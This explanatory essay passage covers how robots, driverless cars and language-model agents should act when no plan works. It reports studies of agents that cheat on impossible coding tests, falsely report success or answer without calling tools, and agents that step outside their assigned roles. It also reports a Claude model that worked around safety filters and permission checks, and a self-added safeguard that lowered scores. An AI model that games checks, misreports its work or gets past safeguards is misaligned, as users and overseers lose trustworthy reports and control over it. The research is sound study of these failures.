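If the wait for a human operator rises from ten seconds to five minutes, the harm from waiting becomes 30 times as large, so a request for help that made sense in the morning may do more harm than good by evening. The harm per minute also rises when an ambulance is stuck behind the car. But a mistake by the car is more likely and more dangerous at a dark junction full of confused drivers. A car that always asks for help, or never does, will get some of these cases wrong. It would do better if it knew the length of the operator's queue before asking.

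The formula also assumes that the assistant's advice is right. Senator Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but here it would have been safer for the car to keep waiting than to act on the assistant's information.

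## Software agents that cannot finish a task

A software agent's failure to finish a task can be harder to notice than a driverless taxi stopping mid-trip and blocking the traffic behind it. The only sign may be the agent's own report of its work, which can be wrong.

Most software agents now run on a language model, which reads the task and the results so far, then generates the next action, such as editing a file, clicking a button or searching a database. A classical planner stops when it runs out of possibilities and can return an exit code for "no plan", but a language model can always generate another action, even when no sequence of actions leads to the goal. Unless the designers add a signal for "no plan", the agent has to work out from its failed attempts that it is stuck.

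An agent in this position may do any of these things:

- It repeats a step that has already failed.
- It stops without explanation, and the user may assume it is still working.
- It asks a person for help.
- It does part of the task, which is reasonable if it tells the user what is missing.
- It reports a success that didn't happen, the plainest form of undisclosed goal change.

Designers can add the missing signal. *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for agents that operate a computer, instructs the agent to report exactly once whether a task is feasible. According to the instructions, an agent with internet access and programming tools can do most things somehow, but such workarounds don't count as genuine success. A task is feasible only if the agent can complete it by permitted means.

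### How often agents notice

Researchers give software agents impossible tasks and count how often they stop. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three strong models solve ordinary tasks, then made the tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. People checked 283 of the resulting 1,036 tasks and confirmed that about 95 percent were impossible with the remaining tools. Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if a necessary tool was missing.

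GPT-5.5 did best but still went ahead with 23.5 percent of the impossible tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, went ahead with 73.9 percent. A model's skill at solvable tasks was a poor guide to whether it would stop on impossible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the most solvable tasks but went ahead with 54.6 percent of the impossible ones. Going ahead and failing used two to five times as much text as stopping early, which costs users more because they usually pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes.

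Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which an agent had gone ahead with a task and its answer counted as correct. In 91 of them, the agent had answered without calling any of the required tools, possibly because it had memorised the public test data. Such an answer may be right, but the user will assume that the agent looked it up.

Splitting the work between two models, one to make the plan and one to carry it out, helped a great deal. The best pair went ahead with only 2.6 percent of the impossible tasks, and the worst with 19.6 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the planner has to list the tools it needs before the executor uses any, so a missing tool shows up early. The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of executor. A planner that rejected every task would score zero on this measure, so a designer also needs to know how many solvable tasks a pair rejects.

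*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a screen by clicking, typing and scrolling. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as "click the delete button to save the file". Others didn't match the screen, such as "click the red button" when every button was blue. The agent could end the task instead of acting, and only that counted as correct. The table shows how often three models ended the task, first without and then with a reminder to check whether the instruction was feasible.

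| Model | Stopped at a self-contradictory instruction | Stopped at an instruction that didn't match the screen | Succeeded at ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% → 50.6% | 1.1% → 48.4% | 76.2% → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.5% → 58.5% | 11.5% → 42.2% | 69.7% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.4% → 47.0% | 7.4% → 36.6% | 77.4% → 76.6% |

The reminder helped a lot and did almost no harm on ordinary tasks, but the models still missed roughly half of the impossible ones. Often they never checked the instruction. In other cases the conflict appeared in their reasoning, but they clicked anyway.

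To deal with this second pattern, Huang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on feasible and infeasible instructions. When the activity on a new instruction resembles the activity on infeasible ones, their method shifts it towards ending the task. With this method and a reminder, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped on 84.2 percent of the self-contradictory instructions and 71.4 percent of those that didn't match the screen, while its success rate on ordinary tasks fell by only one percentage point. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

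These tests are stricter than real work in that each covers a single step on a single screen. In real work, an agent that can't find the red button might sensibly scroll down or ask which button the user meant.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Coding agents usually run tests on their own work, which gives them a way to look finished when they aren't. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, if a function was supposed to return 4, a test might require 5. The agents were told to follow the specification over the tests, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any agent that passed had therefore cheated, because passing the tests meant violating the specification.

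When one test was altered, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 percent of short programming problems but on 76 percent of tasks from real software projects. When the tests for the software projects contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 percent.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under the loosest instructions and 1 percent under the strictest. On the real projects, looser wording raised its cheating rate only from 54 to 66 percent. Stricter instructions may therefore reduce cheating much less in a large codebase than in a small exercise.

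In the main experiment, agents could submit up to ten times and received feedback on the failed tests, but had no option to end the task. Zhong and colleagues then told agents that if they found an error in the task, they could flag it for a human, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49 to 12 percent. Performance on ordinary tasks dropped slightly. Since the models and tasks were the same, much of the cheating seems to have come from the lack of an honest way to stop. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less, however.

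Designers can also limit what the agent can reach. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests preserved their performance and stopped some of the cheating. Checking the work afterwards is less reliable. Language models that reviewed the work caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the real projects.

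### Results for 2026 models

Anthropic tests new Claude models on its own impossible coding tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of the company's reports, gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and AllThings.How gives them for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Cheated with no warning | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
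| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without a warning, Opus 4.7 was no better than the previous model, but it was much better at following an instruction not to cheat. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5 percent, so each model may have made 40 attempts. If so, 45 and 37.5 percent differ by only three attempts, too few to rank the models.

A warning doesn't always reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking* reports that on impossible computer-use tasks, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3 percent of the time without a warning and 3.8 percent with one. Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the warning (31.6 percent) than without it (24 percent).

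False reports of success, the most harmful of the five behaviours, appear to be getting rarer. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest code summaries 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. These results don't show how often the models recognise that a task is impossible, since an agent can fail for hours and then report the failure honestly.

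### Finding another way or calling for help

An agent that knows it is blocked still has to choose what to do. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Bai, Ding and Taylor examined this choice in simulated healthcare work. They wrote 12 tasks set in an emergency department, a long-term rehabilitation centre and a sleep clinic, such as registering patients, delivering supplies and monitoring people overnight. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted every task five times, giving 120 runs.

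Each run had three stages of difficulty: light, medium and heavy. At every stage the agent learned of a new technical fault, a change in the person it was helping, and a change in staffing or queues. Earlier problems stayed unresolved. In one run, the agent was registering a patient with a cut finger when a data transfer timed out. The patient was calm and three people were waiting. At the medium stage, the transfer failed again and the patient's bandage was getting soaked. At the heavy stage, the whole system was down, the patient's hand was going numb, eight people were waiting, and the manual procedure wasn't available either.

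Bai and colleagues distinguish fallbacks from escalations. A fallback is something the agent can do itself that still moves the task forward, such as trying again, using another tool or following a reduced procedure. In the registration task, taking the patient's name verbally and storing it locally is a fallback. Calling a nurse may be sensible, but it is an escalation. Reassuring the patient or recording the fault doesn't count as a fallback either. Their term is broader than "fallback goal" because it includes retrying the original goal.

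The distinction matters because escalating gives work to someone else. A hospital that counted both as "the agent recovered" could miss that its nurses were doing more and more of the registration. The table shows how many of the 120 proposed responses at each stage contained each behaviour; a response can contain several.

| Behaviour | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a fallback that advances the task | 104 | 59 | 31 |
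| Asks for human support | 10 | 111 | 120 |
| Leaves completion to a human | 0 | 54 | 88 |
| Asks an identifiable person or team for a specific action | 5 | 59 | 62 |
| States a limit of its own abilities | 8 | 19 | 34 |
| Goes beyond its assigned role | 6 | 23 | 49 |

At the heavy stage, agents asked for human support in every response, but in 58 of the 120 they didn't tell an identifiable person or team what to do. If an agent alerts "staff", each member may assume that a colleague is handling the problem. Agents also acted outside their roles more often; for example, a registration agent gave first-aid advice. That advice might help a bleeding patient, but the hospital should decide in advance whether it wants a registration agent to give it.

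The shift towards human help was partly built into the scenarios, because each stage was scripted to fail whatever the agent proposed, and later stages removed the alternatives. The agents also only wrote plans and had no tools to carry them out. The study shows what these models propose as their options run out, but it can't show whether they asked for help at the right time or whether their fallbacks would have worked.

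### What users complain about

For evidence from real use, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, an October study, turned to the discussion site Reddit. They collected 163,487 posts from eight communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model searched the posts for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, and sorted them into 23 types. It found 6,623 cases in 4,367 posts. These are some of the types most relevant to a stuck agent:

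| What the agent did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Departed from the expected procedure or agreed plan ("execution deviation") | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Stopped before the task was complete | 4.5% |
| Achieved apparent success without meeting the real objective | 1.9% |
| Made a plan the user didn't expect ("planning failure") | 1.8% |
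| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

In one of the most extreme cases, an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

Mittal and colleagues classify 1.8 percent of the cases as planning failures, but they use the term for a bad or unexpected plan, such as building a new email service when the company already has one. An agent that finds no plan at all is more likely to appear in the table as one that kept running, stopped early or misreported its work. Those rows also include many agents that did have a plan, so the study doesn't show how often agents fail to find a valid one.

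The percentages also don't measure how often agents fail, because they are shares of the complaints, and nobody knows how many tasks went well without anyone posting about them. People are more likely to write about dramatic or expensive failures. Most of the larger communities were about coding. The language model was usually right when it labeled a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human labelers found.

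Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each one descriptions of five types of failure. How often a type appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. For example, excessive flattery made up 1.3 percent of the Reddit cases, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the survey's figures are rough too.

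Users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. A false report of success is much harder to spot than a loop that runs up a large bill. A user who believes the report won't complain about it, so false reports are probably more common than the Reddit figures suggest.

### What an unfinished job leaves behind

Suppose an agent has to rename a field in a company's customer database and update the 50 programs that use it. It locks the database, renames the field, starts a test server and updates 30 programs. Then it discovers that the other 20 belong to the billing team and that it doesn't have permission to edit them. If it stops there, the company is worse off than if the agent had never started, because those 20 programs no longer work, nobody else can update the database, and the test server keeps costing money.

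An agent can prevent most of this by making all-or-nothing changes. It edits a copy, checks that everything works, and replaces the original in one step. If it gets stuck, it leaves the original unchanged. Databases offer this as a transaction, and programmers get a similar effect by working on a separate branch of the code and merging it only when it is ready.

If the agent can't work on a copy, it can save checkpoints, which record a working state to return to. Saving too often wastes time and saving too rarely loses work. Let c be the time it takes to save, m the average time between failures and t the time between checkpoints. The agent spends about c/t of its time saving and, because each failure destroys on average half an interval's work, loses about t/2m of its time to failures. The total, c/t + t/2m, is lowest when:

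t = √(2cm)

If saving takes half a minute and the agent gets stuck every 100 minutes on average, it should save every ten minutes. It should also save before any step that is hard to undo, even if it saved a minute earlier.

Returning to a checkpoint is called rollback. One participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues did this by hand after an agent went beyond its task, using the version-control program Git to list the agent's changes, discard them all and start the fix again. This method restores files Git was already tracking, but it doesn't stop a server, delete new files that Git doesn't track or recall an email. Rollback can also destroy a colleague's work if they have edited the same file since the checkpoint.

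The agent should save any steps it can't undo for last. When booking a trip, for example, it should first reserve a seat and a room that it can cancel for free, and pay only when it has both. If it has to pay for the flight first, it needs a compensating action, such as cancelling for a refund, in case it finds no hotel. The airline may charge a fee for this, so it isn't a true rollback.

An agent caught in a loop may never reach its clean-up step, so its locks and running processes need a clean-up that doesn't depend on it. A separate program can record everything the agent starts or locks, then stop the processes and release the locks when the agent stops making progress or the deadline for releasing them passes. The program should undo or finish any partial edit before it releases the lock.

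Somebody has to take over any remaining work, and they need a written note. For the database task, it could read: "I updated 30 of the 50 programs on a separate branch, and their tests pass. The other 20 belong to the billing team, and I don't have permission to edit them. The live database is unchanged and unlocked. The test server is still running. The billing team needs to approve the change or make it themselves."

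That note lets the next person continue without repeating the agent's work, but writing it doesn't complete the handover. According to Bai and colleagues, a good escalation needs a specific recipient, a specific request, the evidence, a statement of what the agent will keep doing, and confirmation that the recipient has accepted. If nobody on the billing team reads the note, the agent is still responsible for the task but has stopped working on it.

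### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 as guidance on how the model should behave, warns Claude that when a task seems impossible, it should avoid reasoning its way towards cheating, or towards a conclusion that would let it finish some version of the task. Claude may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified. If it declines all or part of a task, it doesn't have to give its reasons, but it must not deliver a worse result while pretending to have done its best.

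OpenAI's Model Spec tries to settle more of this before the work begins. A section OpenAI added in September 2025 requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy", including which subgoals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause to check. The Model Spec also prohibits misleading users by making false statements or deliberately withholding information, so the agent must not falsely report success.

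The two companies give similar advice on asking questions. The Model Spec tells the model to weigh the trouble a wrong assumption could cause against the trouble of asking. The constitution says that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask while it keeps working, and make choices that people can easily see and reverse. It also says Claude should be more willing to pause just before a destructive action.

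The Model Spec and Claude's constitution differ more on how to end work that has gone on too long. Under the Model Spec, an agent's authority should run out after a set time unless someone renews it. The constitution encourages Claude to bring its work to an orderly close, or get a person's attention, if it notices that nobody seems to know it is still running. A time limit is the safer protection against loops, because a separate program can enforce it even if the agent never detects that it is stuck. But cutting the agent off suddenly can leave a database half changed, so the agent also needs enough warning to close its work properly.

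A model may not follow published guidance. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in the constitution, but its monitoring still turned up violations by Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Across ten million responses, that could still be several hundred cases in which the model should have stopped and said that it was blocked.

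## Choosing the order of defaults and testing it

A robot that can wait, ask for help or switch to a fallback goal needs an order of defaults, which is a sequence for trying these options with a time limit or condition for moving from each one to the next. The first and last defaults can stay the same every time, but the best choice in between depends on how long the obstacle will last and whether anyone will answer a request for help.

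### The sequence

For the robot with the soup, the order could be:

1. Make the present state safe. The robot stops and keeps the pot level, or follows the checked route to a clear surface that it already holds.
2. Release what others need, or start the timer that will force the release.
3. Look for the reason there is no plan, for at most 30 seconds.
4. Wait, ask or switch to an approved fallback goal, whichever should cost people least. Allow at most two minutes for waiting and two for asking.
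5. When a limit passes, move on without restarting any timer.
6. End with a default that needs nobody's reply. The robot leaves the pot on the counter, announces where it is and parks out of the way.

The limits add up to four and a half minutes, which is within the five-minute release time for the pot.

A planner should make the system safe before diagnosing the failure, because diagnosis is slow. In *BT-Agent* (2026), Hübel, Lilja and colleagues interrupted a walking four-legged robot. Simple checks running on the robot cut its commanded speed to zero in a median of 19 milliseconds, while the language model took more than three seconds to choose the next action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that a system shouldn't carry on with a high-risk action just because it is still unsure what went wrong.

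The last default can't depend on a person, because the person may be out. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, the UN's new rules for automated driving require a car to bring itself to a safe, controlled state if its fallback driver is missing or doesn't respond. If the robot is lost and can't drive to the counter, its last default may have to be staying put and sounding an alarm.

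### Comparing the costs

For step 4, the robot can compare its options by how many minutes of the cook's time each would take. If the cook loses one minute for each minute the robot waits, and the doorway clears with probability q in any given minute, then waiting until it clears takes 1/q minutes of the cook's time on average.

Asking costs two minutes, and the cook answers and solves the problem with probability r. The fallback, leaving the soup on the counter for someone to carry through, costs four. If the robot asks first and falls back when nobody answers, the expected cost is:

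2 + 4(1 − r)

This is less than 4, the cost of falling back at once, when r is greater than 0.5. In general, asking first is worthwhile when r is greater than the cost of asking divided by the cost of the fallback.

| Situation | Wait until it clears | Ask, then fall back | Fall back at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door rarely clears (q = 0.1), cook nearby (r = 0.9) | 10 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Door rarely clears (q = 0.1), cook busy (r = 0.3) | 10 | 4.8 | 4 |
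| Door clears quickly (q = 0.5), cook nearby (r = 0.9) | 2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Door clears quickly (q = 0.5), cook busy (r = 0.3) | 2 | 4.8 | 4 |

Each of the three defaults is cheapest in at least one row, so no fixed ranking of them would suit every evening.

### Why waiting needs a limit

As with waiting for an answer, a limit makes sense because the robot is usually unsure what is causing the delay.

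Suppose the cook is out, so the robot can only wait or fall back. There is an 80 percent chance that someone is standing in the doorway, and anyone there has a 50 percent chance of leaving each minute. Otherwise, the door is locked and will stay locked. The chance that the way clears in the first minute is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent. Each minute without a change makes it more likely that the door is locked, so the chance falls to 33 percent in the second minute, 25 percent in the third and 17 percent in the fourth.

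Waiting another minute is worthwhile only if the chance of avoiding the four-minute fallback by doing so is above 25 percent. The robot should therefore wait two minutes and then fall back, for an expected total time of 3.2 minutes. Waiting a third minute would not change the expected time, and waiting a fourth would increase it.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, use the same reasoning for a software agent that searches old records for a missing fact. Let p be the probability that the records contain the fact, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability:

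pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.8 and α = 0.5, this gives the percentages for the doorway.

### When the estimates are wrong

A time limit also protects people from a bad estimate. Suppose the robot believes q is 0.5 and chooses to wait. The table shows the expected cost if the true value is different.

| True value of q | Wait with no limit | Wait up to 2 minutes, then fall back | Fall back at once |
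|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 0 | never ends | 6 | 4 |

The limit adds half a minute when the robot's estimate of q is right and saves almost five minutes when q is really 0.1. When the door is locked, the robot would wait forever without the limit. With it, the robot loses two minutes compared with falling back at once.

Misjudging whether the cook will reply also does limited harm, provided the robot eventually stops waiting for an answer. If it expects a reply with probability 0.9 but the cook has gone out, it loses six minutes instead of four.

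A rare but severe harm changes the comparison much more. Suppose that each minute the robot stands holding the pot, there is a one in a thousand chance that someone bumps into it and gets scalded, and that the household considers a scald as bad as losing 3,000 minutes. This adds three minutes to the expected loss from each minute of waiting. With q = 0.5, the expected loss from waiting is now 8 minutes, twice that of the fallback. If the robot puts the pot down first, most of the added loss disappears.

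The result depends on the figure of 3,000 minutes, though, which is hard to defend. At the same risk, a robot that waited two minutes every evening would scald someone about twice in three years, and few households would accept that in return for less carrying. It is safer to set a limit on the risk first and compare only the options within it.

### Whether to ask

In the kitchen example, an answer solves the problem, but people can be vague or mistaken. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) accounts for this in a calculation for a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1. A wrong one carries a penalty of 11 in total, because the robot has to undo it and start over. Asking a question carries a penalty of 3, and the person's answer is right 80 percent of the time, unhelpful 15 percent and wrong 5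 percent.

The robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than about 59 percent of the time, and act on the diagnosis if it is right more often than that. At 40 percent, acting costs 7.0 on average and asking costs 5.4. At 80 percent, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. The threshold falls to 24 percent if a question costs 6, and if a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna gave six open language models that can read images the same choice, and none adjusted how often it asked as the penalty for asking rose from 1 to 10. Three always or nearly always asked. Another asked only 19 to 29 percent of the time, even when the penalty was low. The models were small, and stronger ones may do better. But a designer who has measured how often the robot's diagnoses are right can code the comparison in one line, so there is little reason to leave it to a model's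 judgement.

The robot may also have easier ways to get information than asking a person. When an object slipped from the gripper, a simple program could identify the cause 99 percent of the time from the robot's force sensors, while the best program using camera images did so 55 percent of the time. A robot that asked someone why it had dropped the object would often already have the answer in its sensor data.

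A planner can also ask for help while it waits. The kitchen robot can call the cook, keep watching the doorway and cancel the request if the way clears. When a request can be cancelled, asking the fewest questions is not always best. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, letting an agent withdraw its question lowered the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, but raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50 to 75 percent. The agent asked earlier because asking no longer meant giving up its own search.

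When several agents share one person, the order in which the person answers also matters. Wang and colleagues describe an urgent task A, whose missing fact is probably in the records, and a less urgent task B, whose missing fact probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its fact in the records, leaving the person free for the third task. Scoring each task separately can't produce the right order in both cases.

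Their own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the best possible, and 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. But the model assumes the person always answers eventually and correctly, and it has no fallback goal. It can help decide which agent's question comes first, but designers still have to specify when an agent stops waiting for a reply.

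### What a safeguard costs

Limits like these can prevent harm, but they can also stop a system from finishing work it could have done. The experiment log that Chirra and colleagues published includes a measured case. Claude Fable 5.1 was writing a program for an *Overcooked* kitchen where only the partner can see the recipe and has to signal it. The model added a safeguard that limited the program to two deliveries without a signal.

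With one partner that did signal, the safeguard reduced the average score from 165 to 153.1, a loss of 7 percent. With a partner that did nothing, the program averaged −3.8 using the safeguard. The log entry has no score for that partner without the safeguard, so it doesn't show how many points the safeguard saved.

If one partner in ten does nothing and the rest resemble the signalling partner, the limit would have to save more than 107 points per game with the inactive partner to raise the average score. That is more than five wrong deliveries, at 20 points each. If half the partners do nothing, 12 points are enough. A designer who worries more about the worst game than the average may want the limit anyway, because two wrong deliveries can lose at most 40 points.

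The program scored 180 when paired with a copy of itself, both before and after the change. Testing it only that way would have shown neither the safeguard's drawback nor any benefit.

A safeguard can also help a system complete its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* describes a monitor that rejects a command if it would leave a simulated car unable to complete its mission, for example by using too much fuel. In tests with deliberately faulty commands, the monitor raised the success rate from 44 to 73 percent over 108 runs and used a fallback action about five times per run. A simpler monitor that checked only the current state used a fallback action about 30 times per run and left the success rate at 44 percent. It often intervened too late for the car to complete its mission.

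### Making the planner fail on purpose

Planning failures may be too rare in ordinary use to test an order of defaults, so testers have to cause them. They can take a task the planner solves, then delete a fact, remove an object or block a route, much as Göbelbecker and colleagues did when testing their search for excuses. Because the testers know what they changed, they know the correct diagnosis.

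Tests should vary how long each fault lasts. Otherwise a robot can do well by following one fixed rule, such as always waiting if every blocked door in the test opens after a minute, or never waiting if none does. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) varies fault length for software agents, using permanent, temporary and intermittent faults modelled on incidents from 1,774 software projects.

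Tests should include some faults that look like success. Hübel and colleagues include a robot that reports reaching a viewpoint when it is somewhere else, as well as blocked routes and navigation timeouts. When their agent and a simpler one used the same mid-sized language model, both succeeded in 62.9 percent of tasks without faults. With faults, their agent succeeded in 56.7 percent and the simpler one in 54.9 percent. The gap is small, but one pair of runs with a smaller model shows how it can arise. When both agents met the same blocked route, theirs tried another viewpoint and finished the task. The simpler one retried the blocked path, then kept trying and failing to take a photograph until it had used up its budget.

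Testers must also check that each fault took effect, because if a test calls for a closed door and the door stays open, a pass shows nothing about the robot's defaults. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) planned simulated safety tests for 74 combinations of task, robot controller and fault, but obtained valid evidence for only 63.

Fast simulations can cover many cases but miss physical problems. Hübel and colleagues could run about 11 times as many tests per hour with text descriptions of a home as with a simulator that modelled cameras and movement. Only 57 percent of the runs that succeeded in text also succeeded in the simulator. Testers can use text to find mistakes in the order of defaults, but they need the simulator, and then a real kitchen with cold water in the pot, to find out whether the robot can carry out those defaults.

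### Slow, absent and vague people

Handover tests should include people who reply just after the time limit, promise to come and forget, or never reply, because a test in which a helpful person answers at once will hide most handover problems. Claude Fable 5.1 similarly tested its *Overcooked* program with partners that moved at half speed, to see whether the program would mistake slowness for a misunderstanding. It didn't, although the scores were only about 102 to 104.

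People also don't always answer in the words a robot expects. Pathak and Krishna replaced answers that named the cause with more natural ones, such as saying that the object kept sliding out of the fingers. The share of correct diagnoses fell from 79 to 54 percent for one model and from 77 to 48 percent for another, but barely changed for two others. Testers who measure the benefit of asking with perfectly worded replies can therefore greatly overestimate it.

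The wording of the test can also mislead in the other direction. In the same study, moving "cannot be determined" from last to first in a list of answers almost eliminated that answer in several cases where a model had chosen it most or all of the time. A tester who used only one version could conclude that the model could detect when to stop, when the option's position had caused the response. The test should therefore also vary the order of the options for waiting, asking and falling back.

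### Many failures at once

An order of defaults that works for one robot can fail when many robots use it together, as in the San Francisco power cut. Suppose ten robots in a canteen reach the same locked door, and the one person with a key takes a minute to handle each request. If each robot waits at most two minutes for help, two get it and eight fall back to putting their pots on the counter. If the counter has room for only three pots, five robots are still holding hot soup. A test with one robot would not have revealed a problem with either the time limit or the counter.

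Software companies deliberately cause failures in working systems to test how those systems respond, a practice called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces it to Netflix and applies it to agents that use language models. Testers can do the same with robots, first in simulation, by closing every door at once, cutting the network or giving all the robots the same wrong map.

These tests have to run long enough to show whether a recovery lasts. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes a simulated vehicle with faults in two sensors at once. The vehicle behaved wrongly from 170 to 300 seconds into the run, but its speed briefly settled between 190 and 230 seconds. A test that stopped at 230 seconds could have wrongly recorded a recovery.

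### What to measure

Five measures cover the main ways an order of defaults can go wrong.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Harm | Injuries, damage and broken safety limits, including those in runs that finished the task |
| Time others lose | Minutes for which people or other machines waited, made a detour or did the agent's work |
| Completion | Original goals and fallback goals reached, counted separately |
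| Needless requests | Questions the agent could have answered itself, or that a short wait would have settled |
| False reports of success | Runs in which the agent reported reaching a goal that an independent check shows it missed |

Tests should count harm separately from task completion, because a robot can finish a task unsafely. In Tian and colleagues' tests, 82 runs completed the task despite a safety violation. A test that measured only completion would have counted them all as successes.

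False success needs an independent check for a similar reason. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded software agents at work, then replayed the runs with faults in the tools, such as a timeout or a week-old value. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 tests, and the worst passed 77. The agents rarely crashed and more often used the wrong information confidently. A developer can use the same replay method to change one rule and run the identical failure again to see whether that rule helps.

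Testers can also use replays to find needless requests. If the robot asked the cook for help, they can repeat the run with nobody answering and see whether the doorway clears within the time limit. They should record how urgent the requests are as well as how many there are. In the last stage of Bai and colleagues' simulated hospital work, where the problems were worst, 102 of the 120 requests were urgent. If nearly every request is urgent, a nurse can't use urgency to decide which to answer first.

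Adding the five measures into one score would let a high completion rate offset an injury. A better method is to set limits on harm and false reports, then compare completion, lost time and requests among the systems that stay within those limits.

Showing that a harm is rare takes many tests. If a robot causes no injury in n independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that the risk of injury per trial is below about 3/n. They would therefore need about 3,000 planning failures without an injury to show that the risk is below one in a thousand, and the result would hold only for failures like the ones they tested.

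### What the new driving rules require

The UN's rules for automated driving leave much of the choice of tests to manufacturers. According to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN's vehicle forum that the draft rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. UN News reports that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their test environments are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting their cars' performance on the road.

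This approach partly suits fallback behaviour, because the right default differs between a motorway and a narrow street and no single test could cover both. Monitoring can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test, such as hundreds of cars requesting help at once. But if each company chooses which failures to test and how to measure the results, regulators will struggle to compare them. Regulators could solve this by requiring every company to run a few common tests, including one in which the whole fleet needs help and nobody answers.
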